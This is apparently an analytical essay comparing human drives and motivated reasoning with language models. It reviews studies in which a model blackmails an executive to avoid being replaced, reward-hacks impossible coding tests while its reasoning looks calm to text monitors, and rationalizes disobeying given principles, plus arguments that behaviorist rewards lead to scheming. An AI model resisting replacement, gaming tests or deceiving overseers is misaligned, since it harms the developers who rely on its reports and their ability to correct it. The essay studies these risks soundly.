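The homeostatic model concerns what animals learn to do. To explain how needs affect thought, Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, grouped hunger, thirst, sexual desire, pain, drug craving and emotions as "visceral factors". These factors are pleasant or unpleasant in themselves and change how much a person wants particular things. They are close to what psychologists call affect, meaning felt or bodily states that alter what an organism attends to and does.

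On Loewenstein's account, strong visceral factors narrow attention. A hungry person thinks about food and loses interest in other things. At the extreme, cocaine users report that during a binge they think about almost nothing but the drug, and that sleep, money, family and even survival stop mattering. People also become short-sighted, but only about the thing they need. A hungry person will take a small meal now over a better one tomorrow, yet be as patient as anyone else about money. People also become more selfish, which is why interrogators have used hunger and sleeplessness to make prisoners betray their friends.

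Weak visceral factors do little harm. A slightly sleepy person sensibly leaves work early, but a very sleepy driver may fall asleep at the wheel without deciding to. People also underestimate how much a future need will change their minds. Loewenstein describes a study in which pregnant women said whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. Most preferred to do without it, but most of those women changed their minds once labour began. None changed their minds earlier, even as labour approached, and even women who had given birth before reversed their decisions.

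All this shows that a need can control what someone does, but recruitment also requires the need to make use of the person's reasoning. Loewenstein often describes needs as overriding reasoning instead. Addicts in his account know that they are making a disastrous choice and make it anyway. He also describes a brain-surgery patient who said that she was not hungry, then minutes later rushed to a lunch table and stuffed food into her mouth with both hands. If visceral factors always drove behavior without using reasoning, they would be poor evidence that a drive can direct general intelligence.

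*The Push and Pull of Temptation* offers better evidence. Its three studies compared people in a "cold" state with people in a "hot" state, who were experiencing a drive such as hunger, craving or sexual arousal. When people faced a temptation, the same cognitive processes supported self-control in the cold state and giving in in the hot state. The first study examined how heterosexual men's arousal affected their attention to attractive women. Attention is very different from planning, but here a need does seem to redirect an ordinary mental process toward satisfying it, and not just overpower it.

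People may later misunderstand why they acted as they did. *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* reports that people who were tired explained past behaviour mainly by visceral influences, while people who were not tired underestimated those influences and gave other reasons. This was true of their own behaviour and other people's. A well-fed person explaining what he did when hungry may therefore rationalize without any wish to excuse himself, because he no longer fully appreciates how the hunger felt.

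The body can also direct thinking through involuntary attention, which Byrnes blames for a worried parent's thoughts. He suspects that an itch signal travels from nerves in the skin to the brainstem, then acts on attention without going through the brain's reward-learning system. While a person's arm itches badly, nearly every thought they can form is about the itch. They drop an unpleasant thought, as valence would predict, but its replacement is about the itch too. If involuntary attention constrains thinking tightly enough, only one thought may be possible, so it keeps coming back.

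Hunger probably works through both involuntary attention, which keeps food in mind, and valence, which makes thoughts that promise food attractive. Together, these effects would explain how a need can keep someone working on one problem for hours. This explanation is a plausible synthesis of Byrnes and Loewenstein, though neither tested it.

A language model's context is the closest thing it has to a fixed subject. An instruction at the start of a conversation stays there, and the model can draw on it at every step. But an unmet instruction does not become more pressing with time, and competing text can weaken its influence. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluated goal drift, the tendency of an agent to depart from the goal it was given. Four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, received a goal such as maximizing profit and then came under pressure to pursue another, such as minimizing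 emissions. All four drifted to some extent, but they drifted less when the original instruction was more strongly worded. These models are now old, and newer ones may drift less. Hunger, by contrast, does not usually fade because other people keep talking about something else.

### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* that AI developers need to model "internal states and drives" as well as interaction with the outside world. They assume that current models lack what a living body provides. This is plainly true of hunger but less clear for affect, because a network trained on human writing may have learned another mechanism that serves some of the same functions.

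The most detailed evidence comes from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They looked for representations of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write short stories in which a character felt that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations, the numbers its internal units produce as it processes each token.

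To represent one emotion, the researchers averaged the recorded activations within each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should have been apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for that emotion and subtracted the average across the different emotions. They also removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text. The result is an "emotion vector", a direction in the space of possible activations. The more the network's activations point in that direction at a given token, the more active the vector is.

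The vectors respond to what a text means as well as to its wording. In one test, researchers varied only the amount of Tylenol a user reported taking. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors are also arranged somewhat as people arrange emotions. The main dimension on which they differ correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Sofroniew and colleagues find this unsurprising, since a simple model of word meanings might show the same structure. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports a similar dimension in two small open models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, with correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83, so it is not unique to Claude.

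Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether representations of emotion concepts affect which activities the model chooses. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64 and converted the choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower.

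The researchers then "steered" the model by adding a vector to its activations as it read half of the activities, leaving the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity the model chose half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and about 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors, each vector's steering effect closely followed the correlation they had already measured for it (r = 0.85).

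This is good evidence that the vectors affect the model's stated preferences, but weaker evidence that they act like moods. The steering took place while the model read the description of an activity, so it might have changed what the activity seemed to be. A person would also be less keen on formatting tables if it were described as a hostile act, even if their mood stayed the same.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

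The experiments on misbehaviour bear more directly on the question of recruitment. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes a test in which the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails show that the company will soon replace the model with another AI system and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The "desperate" vector becomes active when the model reads the executive's pleading emails. It becomes active again as the model reasons about how little time it has left, and peaks as the model decides to blackmail him. The activation returns to normal when the model resumes writing ordinary emails.

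An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs in such scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) gives the rates as 72% and 0%, but attributes the 72% to increasing "desperate" and suppressing "calm" together. The released model rarely resorts to blackmail, so the figures are useful mainly for showing that the representation affects behaviour, not for estimating how often blackmail occurs.

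Other vectors had less obvious effects. Reducing "nervous" made blackmail more common, as if the model had lost a reason to hesitate. Moderate steering with "anger" also made blackmail more common. Under strong steering, however, the model told the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Loewenstein describes the same pattern in people, who can take mild anger into account sensibly but tend to act impulsively and pointlessly when very angry. In both cases, moderate emotion leaves planning intact and may even give it direction.

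A second set of tests gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly. In one, it had to write a function that summed a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. After further failures, it identified a mathematical property that all the test lists shared and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would not work for other lists. AI researchers call this reward hacking. The "desperate" vector was low on the first attempt, rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. Steering with "desperate" increased reward hacking on similar tasks, and steering with "calm" reduced it.

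A graph of that vector's activation would look much like a graph of hunger before and after a meal. Pressure grows while a goal remains unmet, a way of relieving it becomes more attractive, and success reduces it. The hypothetical coding assistant with a strong push toward passing tests might behave this way. The experiment shows that repeated failure can activate a representation that makes dishonest ways of succeeding more likely. It doesn't show that the model had a separate drive to pass tests, since passing them was its assigned task.

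The model's text did not always show this. When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated with capitalized outbursts and open talk of cheating. When they increased "desperate", it cheated just as much, but in some cases its reasoning was composed and methodical. Someone monitoring only the text for signs of agitation would have missed these cases. A person in a strong visceral state can also appear calm, but the body often gives other signs.

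### What follows the text and what persists

The resemblance to hunger is limited. Sofroniew and colleagues emphasize that the vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current part of the text or to the words about to come. If Claude writes a story about a frightened character, its vectors represent the character's fear, and when the story ends they may return to Claude's own reactions. Activations at the end of a user's message were only weakly related to those just before the assistant's reply, which predicted the reply's emotional tone much better. The researchers found no evidence that the assistant has an emotional state held in persistent neural activity.

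The model can still use emotions from earlier in the text. A transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models, can use what it computed for earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In one experiment, a user says that a ten-year marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in exactly the same words. In the later layers, the difference in the "happy" vector carries over into the identical description and becomes very pronounced just before the reply. The model can work out the emotional situation again at each step from what came before, without maintaining a continuous mood.

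This could make desperation last only as long as the text that supports it stays in the context. If so, deleting the failed attempts should remove most of it, whereas a person who forgot about missing lunch would still be hungry. Researchers could test this by letting a model fail a task several times, replacing the record with a neutral summary, and measuring the "desperate" vector and the rate of cheating on the next attempt.

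The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these representations should be called "functional emotions". In their view, human emotions both interpret a situation and reorganize how a person responds to it. They accept that Claude does some of the interpreting. But they argue that because brain-imaging studies find no consistent pattern for each human emotion, a single, reliable vector for fear looks more like knowledge about fear than like being afraid. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) similarly concludes that the evidence concerns emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions.

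This objection matters less for recruitment, because a representation of desperation could make a model more likely to plan blackmail even if that representation resembles nothing in a human brain.

Their objection about the second function is more relevant. When people are afraid, their attention narrows, their decisions speed up and their bodies prepare to act, and these changes last as long as the fear does. Goldenberg and Gross argue that nothing like this happens in Claude, because each pass through the network has the same fixed structure and the emotion vectors influence the output as any other information in the context would. They say a crowd under threat can show collective fear because its attention narrows and its decisions speed up, so they don't require a body, and they would accept the same sort of evidence from a language model.

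Goldenberg and Gross are right that Anthropic's experiments mostly measured what the model did rather than how its processing changed. But a fixed structure does not rule out a narrowing of attention. A transformer's current activations determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and steering changes those activations. The time a model takes to decide can also vary, since it can write a long or a short chain of thought before it acts. Researchers could check whether a model steered toward desperation considers fewer alternatives, opens fewer of the documents available to it, or decides sooner. So far, Goldenberg and Gross have identified a gap in the evidence more than a known difference between models and people.

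### Whether a drive to score well can be satisfied

People stop wanting food once they have eaten enough. Under a 2026 proposal, AI developers would exploit a similar property in models, if models have it. Suppose training has left a model with an unintended preference that developers can easily satisfy, such as wanting a high score on each task. The developers would promise the model a high score regardless of the quality of its work, as long as they did not catch it undermining their control, and would add a small bonus for good work. The model would then have little to gain from cheating and a lot to lose.

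An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that honest work on a hard task would score 0.4, and that cheating would score 1 if undetected and 0 if detected. A model that cared only about its expected score would cheat whenever the chance of detection was below 60%. Now suppose the developers guarantee 0.95 for any run in which they detect no misconduct and add 0.05 times the task score, while detected cheating still scores 0. Honest work would then score 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.97, and undetected cheating would score 1, so the model would cheat only if the chance of detection were below 3%.

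The calculation assumes that the drive is a goal with an upper limit, which the model pursues by comparing expected results. A model that valued every additional point equally, over any number of tasks, would always have a reason to seek more. Another model might have no goal of scoring well, only habits that training strengthened because they earned high scores. Such a model would keep writing special cases to pass tests even if someone had promised it full marks, much as a person may keep eating from a bowl of nuts without being hungry. The comparison with hunger holds only if the model has a limited goal, and training by reward does not guarantee that it will.

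The satisfaction would also have to reach the model somehow. Keramati and Gutkin discuss experiments in which thirsty animals learned to work a key for water they could taste, but not for the same amount delivered straight to the stomach, even though that water also helped relieve their thirst. A language model has no equivalent of the stomach. It ordinarily doesn't see its reward while it writes, so the reward cannot satisfy anything during the run. Any relief has to come from a promise the model reads or an expectation it learned in earlier training, and the model has to believe it. Developers often test models in invented situations, which gives the models some reason to doubt a generous offer.

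Even a successful guarantee could have unwelcome effects. If a preference for a high score kept a model working after its tenth failure, satisfying that preference might make it give up sooner. Further training could restore its effort, but might also teach it a preference that the guarantee does not cover. A harder problem is that the model's other drives might then have more influence. In the homeostatic model, feeding the hungry animal raises the value of a drink from about 1.1 to 9. Similarly, a model with a guaranteed score might pay more attention to being helpful, or to a more ambitious misaligned aim if it had one. Satisfying the easily satisfied preference is therefore a better idea when developers have good evidence that the model has no worse aims.

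Researchers could test the proposal by giving a model impossible programming tasks with and without a guaranteed score, then comparing how often it cheats and how active its "desperate" emotion vector is. If a believable guarantee reduced both, the model's drive would appear to be one that can be satisfied. If the model cheated just as often with the guarantee, habit would be the more likely explanation. Anthropic suggests a different remedy, training models not to associate failing tests with desperation. That would reduce the pressure that builds up during a task without changing what the model stands to gain.

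Building a homeostatic goal into a language model would test more directly what needs contribute to motivated reasoning. *Gubernaut* (Sharma, 2026) describes a homeostatic controller for language model agents, but it sits outside the model and doesn't give the model a need. The controller reads numbers for the intensity, valence and repetitiveness of an interaction and returns a setting meant to keep the agent from escalating an argument, giving in to flattery or getting stuck. To create a need, researchers might give a model a reserve that runs down as it works, reward it for keeping the reserve near a target, and see whether its judgments on other subjects become biased toward refilling it. In a suggestive example from Anthropic, the "desperate" vector became active late in a long coding session, when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget.

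### Pressure without a body

Motivated reasoning in people doesn't seem to depend on bodily needs, so AI systems' lack of such needs probably doesn't defeat the argument from people to AI. The people in Kunda's review who overrated a prospective date, or their own sociability, had no unmet bodily need. People also engage in politically motivated reasoning when they aren't hungry. Affect may still be necessary in these cases, as the dissonance experiments suggest, but a set point that the body maintains is not.

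Bodily needs matter more in the human cases that come closest to recruitment. An addict's craving returns day after day, whatever else is happening, and can turn the addict's planning back to the same goal each time. A language model has no bodily need that would do this. Nothing in the coding assistant grows more urgent between tasks, and desperation from one conversation does not carry over to the next unless stored notes or other text bring it back. Addiction is therefore weak evidence that a drive in such a model would keep directing its planning toward satisfying that drive over a long period.

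A deadline, a shrinking budget or repeated failures can put a model under pressure during a task. In Anthropic's experiments, a representation linked to that kind of pressure made cheating and blackmail more likely. Pressure can build when an agent works for hours on something it cannot do honestly, because its record of failures keeps growing. Because a model has no body, the pressure on it is shorter and depends more on its circumstances than the pressure on a person. The human comparison is therefore more informative about long, failing tasks than about what a model will do when nothing is going wrong.

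## Reward during thought and gradient updates in training

A person planning dinner may warm to the idea of pasta, remember that there is no cheese, and lose interest within a second or two. In Byrnes's account, the brain scores each thought as it occurs, and the score influences what the person thinks next. By contrast, a language model's training program scores an answer once the model has finished writing it, and after training there is usually no score at all. If motivated reasoning in people depends on rewards that act during thought, a trained model may lack something needed for it.

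### Prediction errors and dopamine

Theories of learning from reward give the main role to the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Because many rewards come late, the usual formula also counts a change in prospects:

*δ* = *r* + *γV*(next) − *V*(current)

Here *r* is the reward received now, *V*(current) is the reward the animal expected from the situation it was in, and *V*(next) is the reward it expects from the situation it has just entered. The factor *γ*, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. After each step the animal adjusts *V*(current) by a fraction of *δ*.

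Suppose a monkey sees a light at unpredictable times and gets juice worth 1 a moment later, with *γ* at 0.9. At first the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the monkey corrects a tenth of the error each time, the value of the light rises to 0.1, then to 0.19, and eventually to nearly 1. The juice then produces an error of 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, while the light, which the monkey could not predict, produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. If the light comes on and no juice follows, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

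Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997) that dopamine cells in the midbrain signal errors in predicting reward. In monkeys, the cells fired in a burst when juice came unexpectedly. After the monkeys learned that a cue predicted juice, the cells fired at the cue instead of the juice. When the expected juice didn't come, their firing briefly dropped below its usual rate. Computer scientists had already developed a formula for these errors as a way for machines to learn, which is one reason people compare brains with AI training.

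Dopamine is a neuromodulator, a chemical that changes the way many neurons respond and learn at once. It seems to affect both what an animal learns, by strengthening or weakening recently active connections between neurons, and what the animal pursues now. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine will starve beside a full bowl of food, yet they swallow food placed in their mouths and still react to sweetness as if they liked it. They seem to remember what the food is worth but lack the motivation to get it.

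*A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking* describes earlier findings that investors check their portfolios more often when they expect good news, and that dopamine regions in the human midbrain respond to a chance to learn something according to how welcome the news is likely to be. This fits the idea that people choose their evidence partly by how pleasant they expect it to be. However, the findings concern which information people choose to look at, not how they interpret it.

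### Dopamine and bad news

Sharot, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012), in *How Dopamine Enhances an Optimism Bias in Humans*, tested whether dopamine also affects how people interpret news. Twenty-one participants took L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine function, and a placebo on separate days a week apart. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which was given on which day. On each day, participants estimated their chances of suffering each of 40 misfortunes, such as robbery or Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate they saw the average risk for people like them, and about 15 minutes later they estimated all 40 again.

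If someone estimates her risk of robbery at 40% and learns that the average is 30%, that is good news. If she had estimated 20%, it would be bad news. L-DOPA did not significantly change how much people revised their estimates after good news. After bad news, they revised them less on the drug than on the placebo, a pattern seen in 76% of participants. The drug did not change their mood or reaction times, or make them forget the bad news.

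Sharot and colleagues suggest that L-DOPA interferes with the dips in dopamine that signal a worse-than-expected outcome. If the drug keeps dopamine high, a dip may not go low enough for the brain to register. Patients with Parkinson's disease who take such drugs also learn less from bad outcomes, which supports the suggestion. But the study did not record dopamine activity, and reading a statistic about robbery differs a good deal from failing to get juice. A second group of 19 people took citalopram, which acts on the neuromodulator serotonin, and showed no change. This is weak evidence about serotonin because the researchers did not measure how much of the drug reached the blood.

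Sharot, Kanai and colleagues found the opposite effect when they used magnetic pulses to disrupt the left inferior frontal gyrus, an area at the front of the brain. People then took bad news into account as readily as good news. Disrupting the same area on the right did not have this effect.

### The dispute over optimistic updating

These studies assume that people ordinarily revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. In *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016), Shah, Harris and colleagues argued that this pattern is a statistical artefact. They simulated perfectly rational agents with no wishes, and these agents appeared optimistic too.

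For example, suppose a woman has good reason to think that her odds of being robbed are half the average odds. (A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1 − *p*).) The true average risk is 30%. If she had guessed that the average was 40%, she would put her own risk at 25%, and on learning the true figure she should lower it by 7.4 points to 17.6%. If she had guessed 20%, she would start at 11.1% and should raise her estimate by only 6.5 points to the same 17.6%. Her guess about the average was off by ten points in both cases, but the rational response to the good news is larger.

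The method can also misclassify good news as bad. In an example from the other side of the dispute, a man thinks his own risk of robbery is 10% and the average is 40%, then learns that the average is 30%. Experimenters who compare 30% with his 10% will record this as bad news, even though robbery is less common than he thought. By Bayes' rule, the standard for rationally revising beliefs, he should lower his own estimate to about 6.7%. If he does, the experimenters will count him as having ignored bad news.

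Shah and colleagues ran five experiments, analysed them in several ways and found no evidence of optimistic updating. When they also tested positive events, people learnt less from good news, such as hearing that their chance of living past 90 was higher than they had thought (Medical Xpress, 2016). A wish for a pleasant future should have made people learn more from such news.

Garrett and Sharot (2017) answered each point in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*. Two earlier studies had asked people to guess the average risk as well as their own, and the bias remained after the researchers used those guesses to reclassify the news. The artefact in the simulation also depended on agents who thought they were safer than average. If the woman's odds of robbery were double the average, she would rationally lower her estimate by 11 points or raise it by 12.8, so she would look like a pessimist.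 The simulated agents had an average odds ratio of 0.70, compared with 1.12 in Garrett and Sharot's data from real people and 1.55 in another group's.

Those averages are less reassuring than they look, because ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equal and opposite departures from 1 but average 1.25. A better test compares each person's revision with the one Bayes' rule requires of that person. Garrett and Sharot did this for 32 participants and found that people strayed further from the rational answer after bad news than after good news. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, found the same in 27 participants, whose rational revisions would have been larger after bad news. *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* gives more weight to the objection that the bias is an artefact, and reports widespread conservatism, meaning that people revise their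 beliefs less than the rational standard requires.

Garrett and Sharot attributed the result for welcome events to the choice of questions. Most of the events that Shah and colleagues used were fairly rare, which left more room to revise an estimate downward than upward. Garrett and Sharot simulated people who guessed at random and then moved a random distance toward the true figure. With the skewed lists, the simulated people looked optimistic about misfortunes and pessimistic about welcome events in all 1,000 runs. With balanced lists, a significant difference appeared in only 5% of runs, as expected by chance. Garrett and Sharot then ran a new study of everyday events with a balanced list and found optimistic updating for both misfortunes and welcome events.

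The debate then turned to neutral events. Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, reported lopsided updating for these too, which wishful thinking could hardly explain. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, tried to replicate the result with 100 participants, using events such as buying laundry detergent, and found no difference. They also reanalysed the pooled data from Burton and colleagues' experiments. One method showed a clear effect, and three gave *p*-values of 0.06 or 0.07, which Garrett and Sharot count as failures. Together, these four results are weak evidence that there is no effect. Garrett and Sharot, who are a party to the dispute, made the only replication attempt listed in FORRT's *Optimism where there is none*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

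On balance, the bias seems real but modest, and the method used to measure it can easily exaggerate or hide it. The objection applies less to the L-DOPA result than to the bias itself, because the same people did the task with and without the drug. An artefact present on both days cannot explain a difference between them, unless the drug also changed people's first estimates or how they compared themselves with others. The result still comes from one small study. If it holds, a chemical involved in reward can alter what people believe during the few minutes when they take in the news, and an ordinary language model has no equivalent to taking that drug.

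### How training strengthens a style of reasoning

Reinforcement learning on language models usually uses policy gradient methods, in which each update changes the weights in the direction that would raise the average reward.

Suppose a coding assistant reports on its own work and reasons about it in one of two styles. In the self-serving style, it looks for reasons why a failing test doesn't matter, and in the even-handed style, it weighs the failure fairly. It starts out using the self-serving style 10% of the time. Graders find the self-serving reports more convincing, so they reward 80% of them, compared with 40% of the even-handed ones.

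If *p* is the probability of the self-serving style, the average reward is

0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.4*p*.

Training adjusts the log-odds of the self-serving style, *x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value while the style's probability *p* stays between 0 and 1. The average reward rises with *x* at a rate of 0.4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.036 at the start. One exact gradient step of size 10 adds 0.36 to the log-odds, raising them from −2.197 to −1.837 and the probability from 10% to about 13.7%. Three more steps of the same size raise the probability to about 20%, 33% and 54%. The change speeds up because the model tries the style more often, which gives the graders more chances to reward it.

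In a real training run, these percentages are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate the slope from samples. The average reward at the start is 0.44, so a self-serving report that earns a reward of 1 scores 0.56 above average. Such a report pushes the log-odds up in proportion to 0.56 × 0.9 = 0.504, while a self-serving report that earns nothing pushes them down in proportion to 0.44 × 0.9 = 0.396. Since four in five self-serving reports earn the reward, the pushes add up to an increase. This doesn't require anyone to intend it or the model to want to look good.

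Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes reinforcement learning as selecting "cognitive patterns" by the behaviour they lead to. If picking up trash earns a reward, training strengthens whatever circuit makes the model reach for nearby trash. Similarly, training strengthens the self-serving style because of the reports it leads to, regardless of what happens inside the network when the model uses it.

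Some training programs compute a prediction error at every token, using the same formula that fits the dopamine cells. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward a half-written answer will earn, and the error is the change in that estimate plus any reward. But the program uses these errors only to change the weights, after the model has finished the answer, and developers normally drop the critic when training ends. A falling estimate can therefore make a line of reasoning less probable in later answers, but it can't make the model abandon that line partway through the current one.

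Gradient updates in training resemble dopamine's role in learning, but not its role in current pursuit. This difference doesn't defeat the argument from people to AI, because training can produce in advance much the same selection that a reward signal would produce during thought. If answers that dwell on a failing test tend to score badly, the updates will make the model less likely to dwell on one. The finished model will then drop the subject without a reward signal at that moment, much as an experienced chess player passes over a bad opening without feeling disappointed again.

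Human reasoning should still be more flexible. A person's brain can revalue a thought as soon as circumstances change, so someone who hears that honest reports now earn a bonus may find the failing test more interesting. The trained model's habit reflects what was rewarded on average in past training, and the model can depart from it only if something in its context, such as an instruction, outweighs it.

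Some systems do use a scorer during reasoning. A model writes several possible next steps, and a second network scores them to choose which to continue. This is much closer to the brain's signal in Byrnes's account, because the scores determine which thoughts are kept during reasoning. If the scorer favoured steps that made success look near, the system could reason in a biased way even if the model writing the steps were unbiased.

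### Rewards for thoughts and rewards for behaviour

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on outward actions and the state of the world. Most AI research uses rewards of this kind. The reward for a chatbot's reply is one example, because the scorer takes in text and returns a number. An exception is a curiosity reward, which an artificial agent receives for encountering things that are new to it.

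Byrnes thinks many human rewards depend on what the person is thinking. He attributes these rewards to the inborn drives behind sociability, morality, norm-following and self-image. He suggests that older parts of the brain can crudely read the thoughts in newer parts and issue reward or displeasure accordingly. For example, a woman who is alone can feel ashamed of a plan she has told nobody about and will never carry out. This is a hypothesis that neuroscientists have not established.

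Rewards for thoughts could either encourage motivated reasoning or discourage it. They would encourage it when a flattering belief is pleasant in itself. In Kunda's research, both extraverts and introverts came to see themselves as more sociable after hearing that sociability was an advantage, and the thought of having the better trait may have been rewarding enough to cause this. Rewards for thoughts would discourage motivated reasoning in someone who takes pride in being fair, because she would find it unpleasant to notice herself making an excuse, even if no one else could ever catch her.

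A model whose rewards depend only on its output should lack both. Suppose the coding assistant sometimes writes a comforting remark in its reasoning that makes no difference to the final report. Reports with the remark then score the same on average as reports without it, so the updates that make the remark more likely cancel those that make it less likely. Training systematically reinforces only thoughts that go with a better grade, so any bias the model acquires from reward should lean toward what graders accept. The model may still produce comforting thoughts because its training text contains so many of them.

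The missing restraint worries Byrnes more. He argues that punishing an AI for lying gives the same training signal as punishing it for lying and getting caught, and that the AI will end up avoiding only lies that get caught. He compares it to a prisoner who has been punished for several failed escape attempts. If a riot leaves the gate open and the guards gone, the prisoner will walk out, because his punishments taught him which attempts fail but didn't stop him from wanting to leave.

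The example of the two styles shows when this would happen. Suppose that graders withhold the reward whenever they notice that a report is self-serving. If they notice half of the time, self-serving reports earn the reward 40% of the time instead of 80%, the same as even-handed ones, and training favours neither style. If they notice more often, training makes the self-serving style less common. The result is different if graders always notice clumsy self-serving reports but never notice subtle ones, because the subtle ones still earn the reward 80% of the time. Training then removes the clumsy version and strengthens the subtle one, provided that the model can produce the two separately.

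Byrnes goes much further, and expects powerful AI systems with such rewards to end up pretending to be cooperative while looking for chances to seize power. He admits that reinforcement learning doesn't always find the strategy that would get the most reward, and his argument is mainly about a kind of AI that no one has built, which would learn as a brain does. He wrote in 2025 that language models got most of their ability from pre-training, and that training on human preferences mostly made their output more polite and relevant. He was more worried about training with automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests, because models trained this way had often lied and cheated.

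This difference in where ability comes from affects how a drive recruits intelligence. Byrnes describes people as having one learning system that both shapes what they want and develops their skill at getting it, so their wants and planning develop together. In a language model, pre-training supplies much of the skill before any reward arrives. A drive added in post-training can potentially draw on a great deal of intelligence, but it is not guaranteed to be connected to all of that intelligence. Byrnes leaves open whether later language models will get most of their ability from reinforcement learning instead, but he thinks his argument would apply equally well if they did.

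### Training against later instructions

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) found that a small model, when told to do the opposite of what training had rewarded, often disobeyed while arguing that it was following its instructions. If rewards left only a tendency to give certain answers, the model should have either obeyed or plainly disobeyed.

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with about eight billion weights, in five separate settings. In one, they rewarded it for complying with harmful requests, using 300 requests from a standard safety test. In two others, the model chose between a certain, middling outcome and a gamble, and they rewarded the safe option in one and the risky option in the other. In the last two, it chose between a smaller payoff now and a larger one later, and they rewarded a different choice in each. The training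 sets were small, with 230 to 238 examples, and they kept about 60 more for testing.

The model had to write its reasoning and then its answer. It produced 16 responses for each example, and the training used the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. A method called KTO then made responses like the highest-scoring one more probable and responses like the lowest-scoring one less probable. KTO is mathematically different from the exact gradient step above, but it also changes the weights after the output is scored. Howe and Carroll repeated the process ten times, by which point the model usually earned close to the maximum reward.

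They then gave each model a "constitution", a set of principles in its context that opposed its training. The model that had learned to take the money now, for example, had to follow principles that favoured waiting. As training went on, the models followed these principles less, and more of them reinterpreted the principles or played down the harm in their reasoning. In one case, the model was given a principle of long-term value but favoured an immediate payoff, remarking, "I may not even need it in a year". Another model concluded that a racist essay would benefit society by making people angry enough to fight racism.

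A model trained to prefer safety justified not following instructions to take risks, and a model trained to prefer risk did the same with instructions to be safe. Opposite pairs like this are the most informative part of the design because Llama's original leanings can't explain both results. The direction of the argument depended on which answers had been rewarded in training, although no reward was present when the model wrote it.

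To measure the change, Howe and Carroll had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rate each piece of reasoning from 1 for fully genuine to 5 for fully motivated. The ratings rose over training in all five settings. One of the researchers then rated 50 examples from late in training in one setting. The researcher and Gemini gave the same score in 27 cases and were within one point of each other in 46. When a smaller model read the reasoning as a monitor, it sometimes approved answers that it had correctly rejected when it saw them alone.

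### Whether the trained preference is a want

The order of the prompt considerably affects what these results show. Outside the harmful-requests setting, the main version asked the model to say what it thought the right answer was before it worked through the principles. Training had already fixed that first answer in many cases, so the reasoning that followed was close to rationalization. Howe and Carroll reply that the model writes its whole response in one pass and can anticipate, when it gives its first answer, that it will have to justify it. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't show that this anticipation affected the answer.

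Howe and Carroll also ran a version that told the model to follow the principles, with no preliminary answer. The models followed the principles more often in this version, but in most settings they still did so less as training went on, and biased reasoning usually increased, though less smoothly. This version and the harmful-requests setting are better evidence for motivated reasoning, because the argument comes before the conclusion and could have led to a different one. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once and report no margins of error, so the uneven trends are hard to interpret.

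Some of the rise in the judge's ratings may reflect only the rise in forbidden answers, because the judge saw the principles along with the reasoning, and an argument for something the principles forbid will usually look strained. Agreement with a human rater doesn't rule this out, since a person reading the same text could be influenced in the same way. It would help to have judges rate only the early part of the reasoning, before the conclusion is visible, and to compare it with reasoning from models that reached the same conclusion without being trained toward it.

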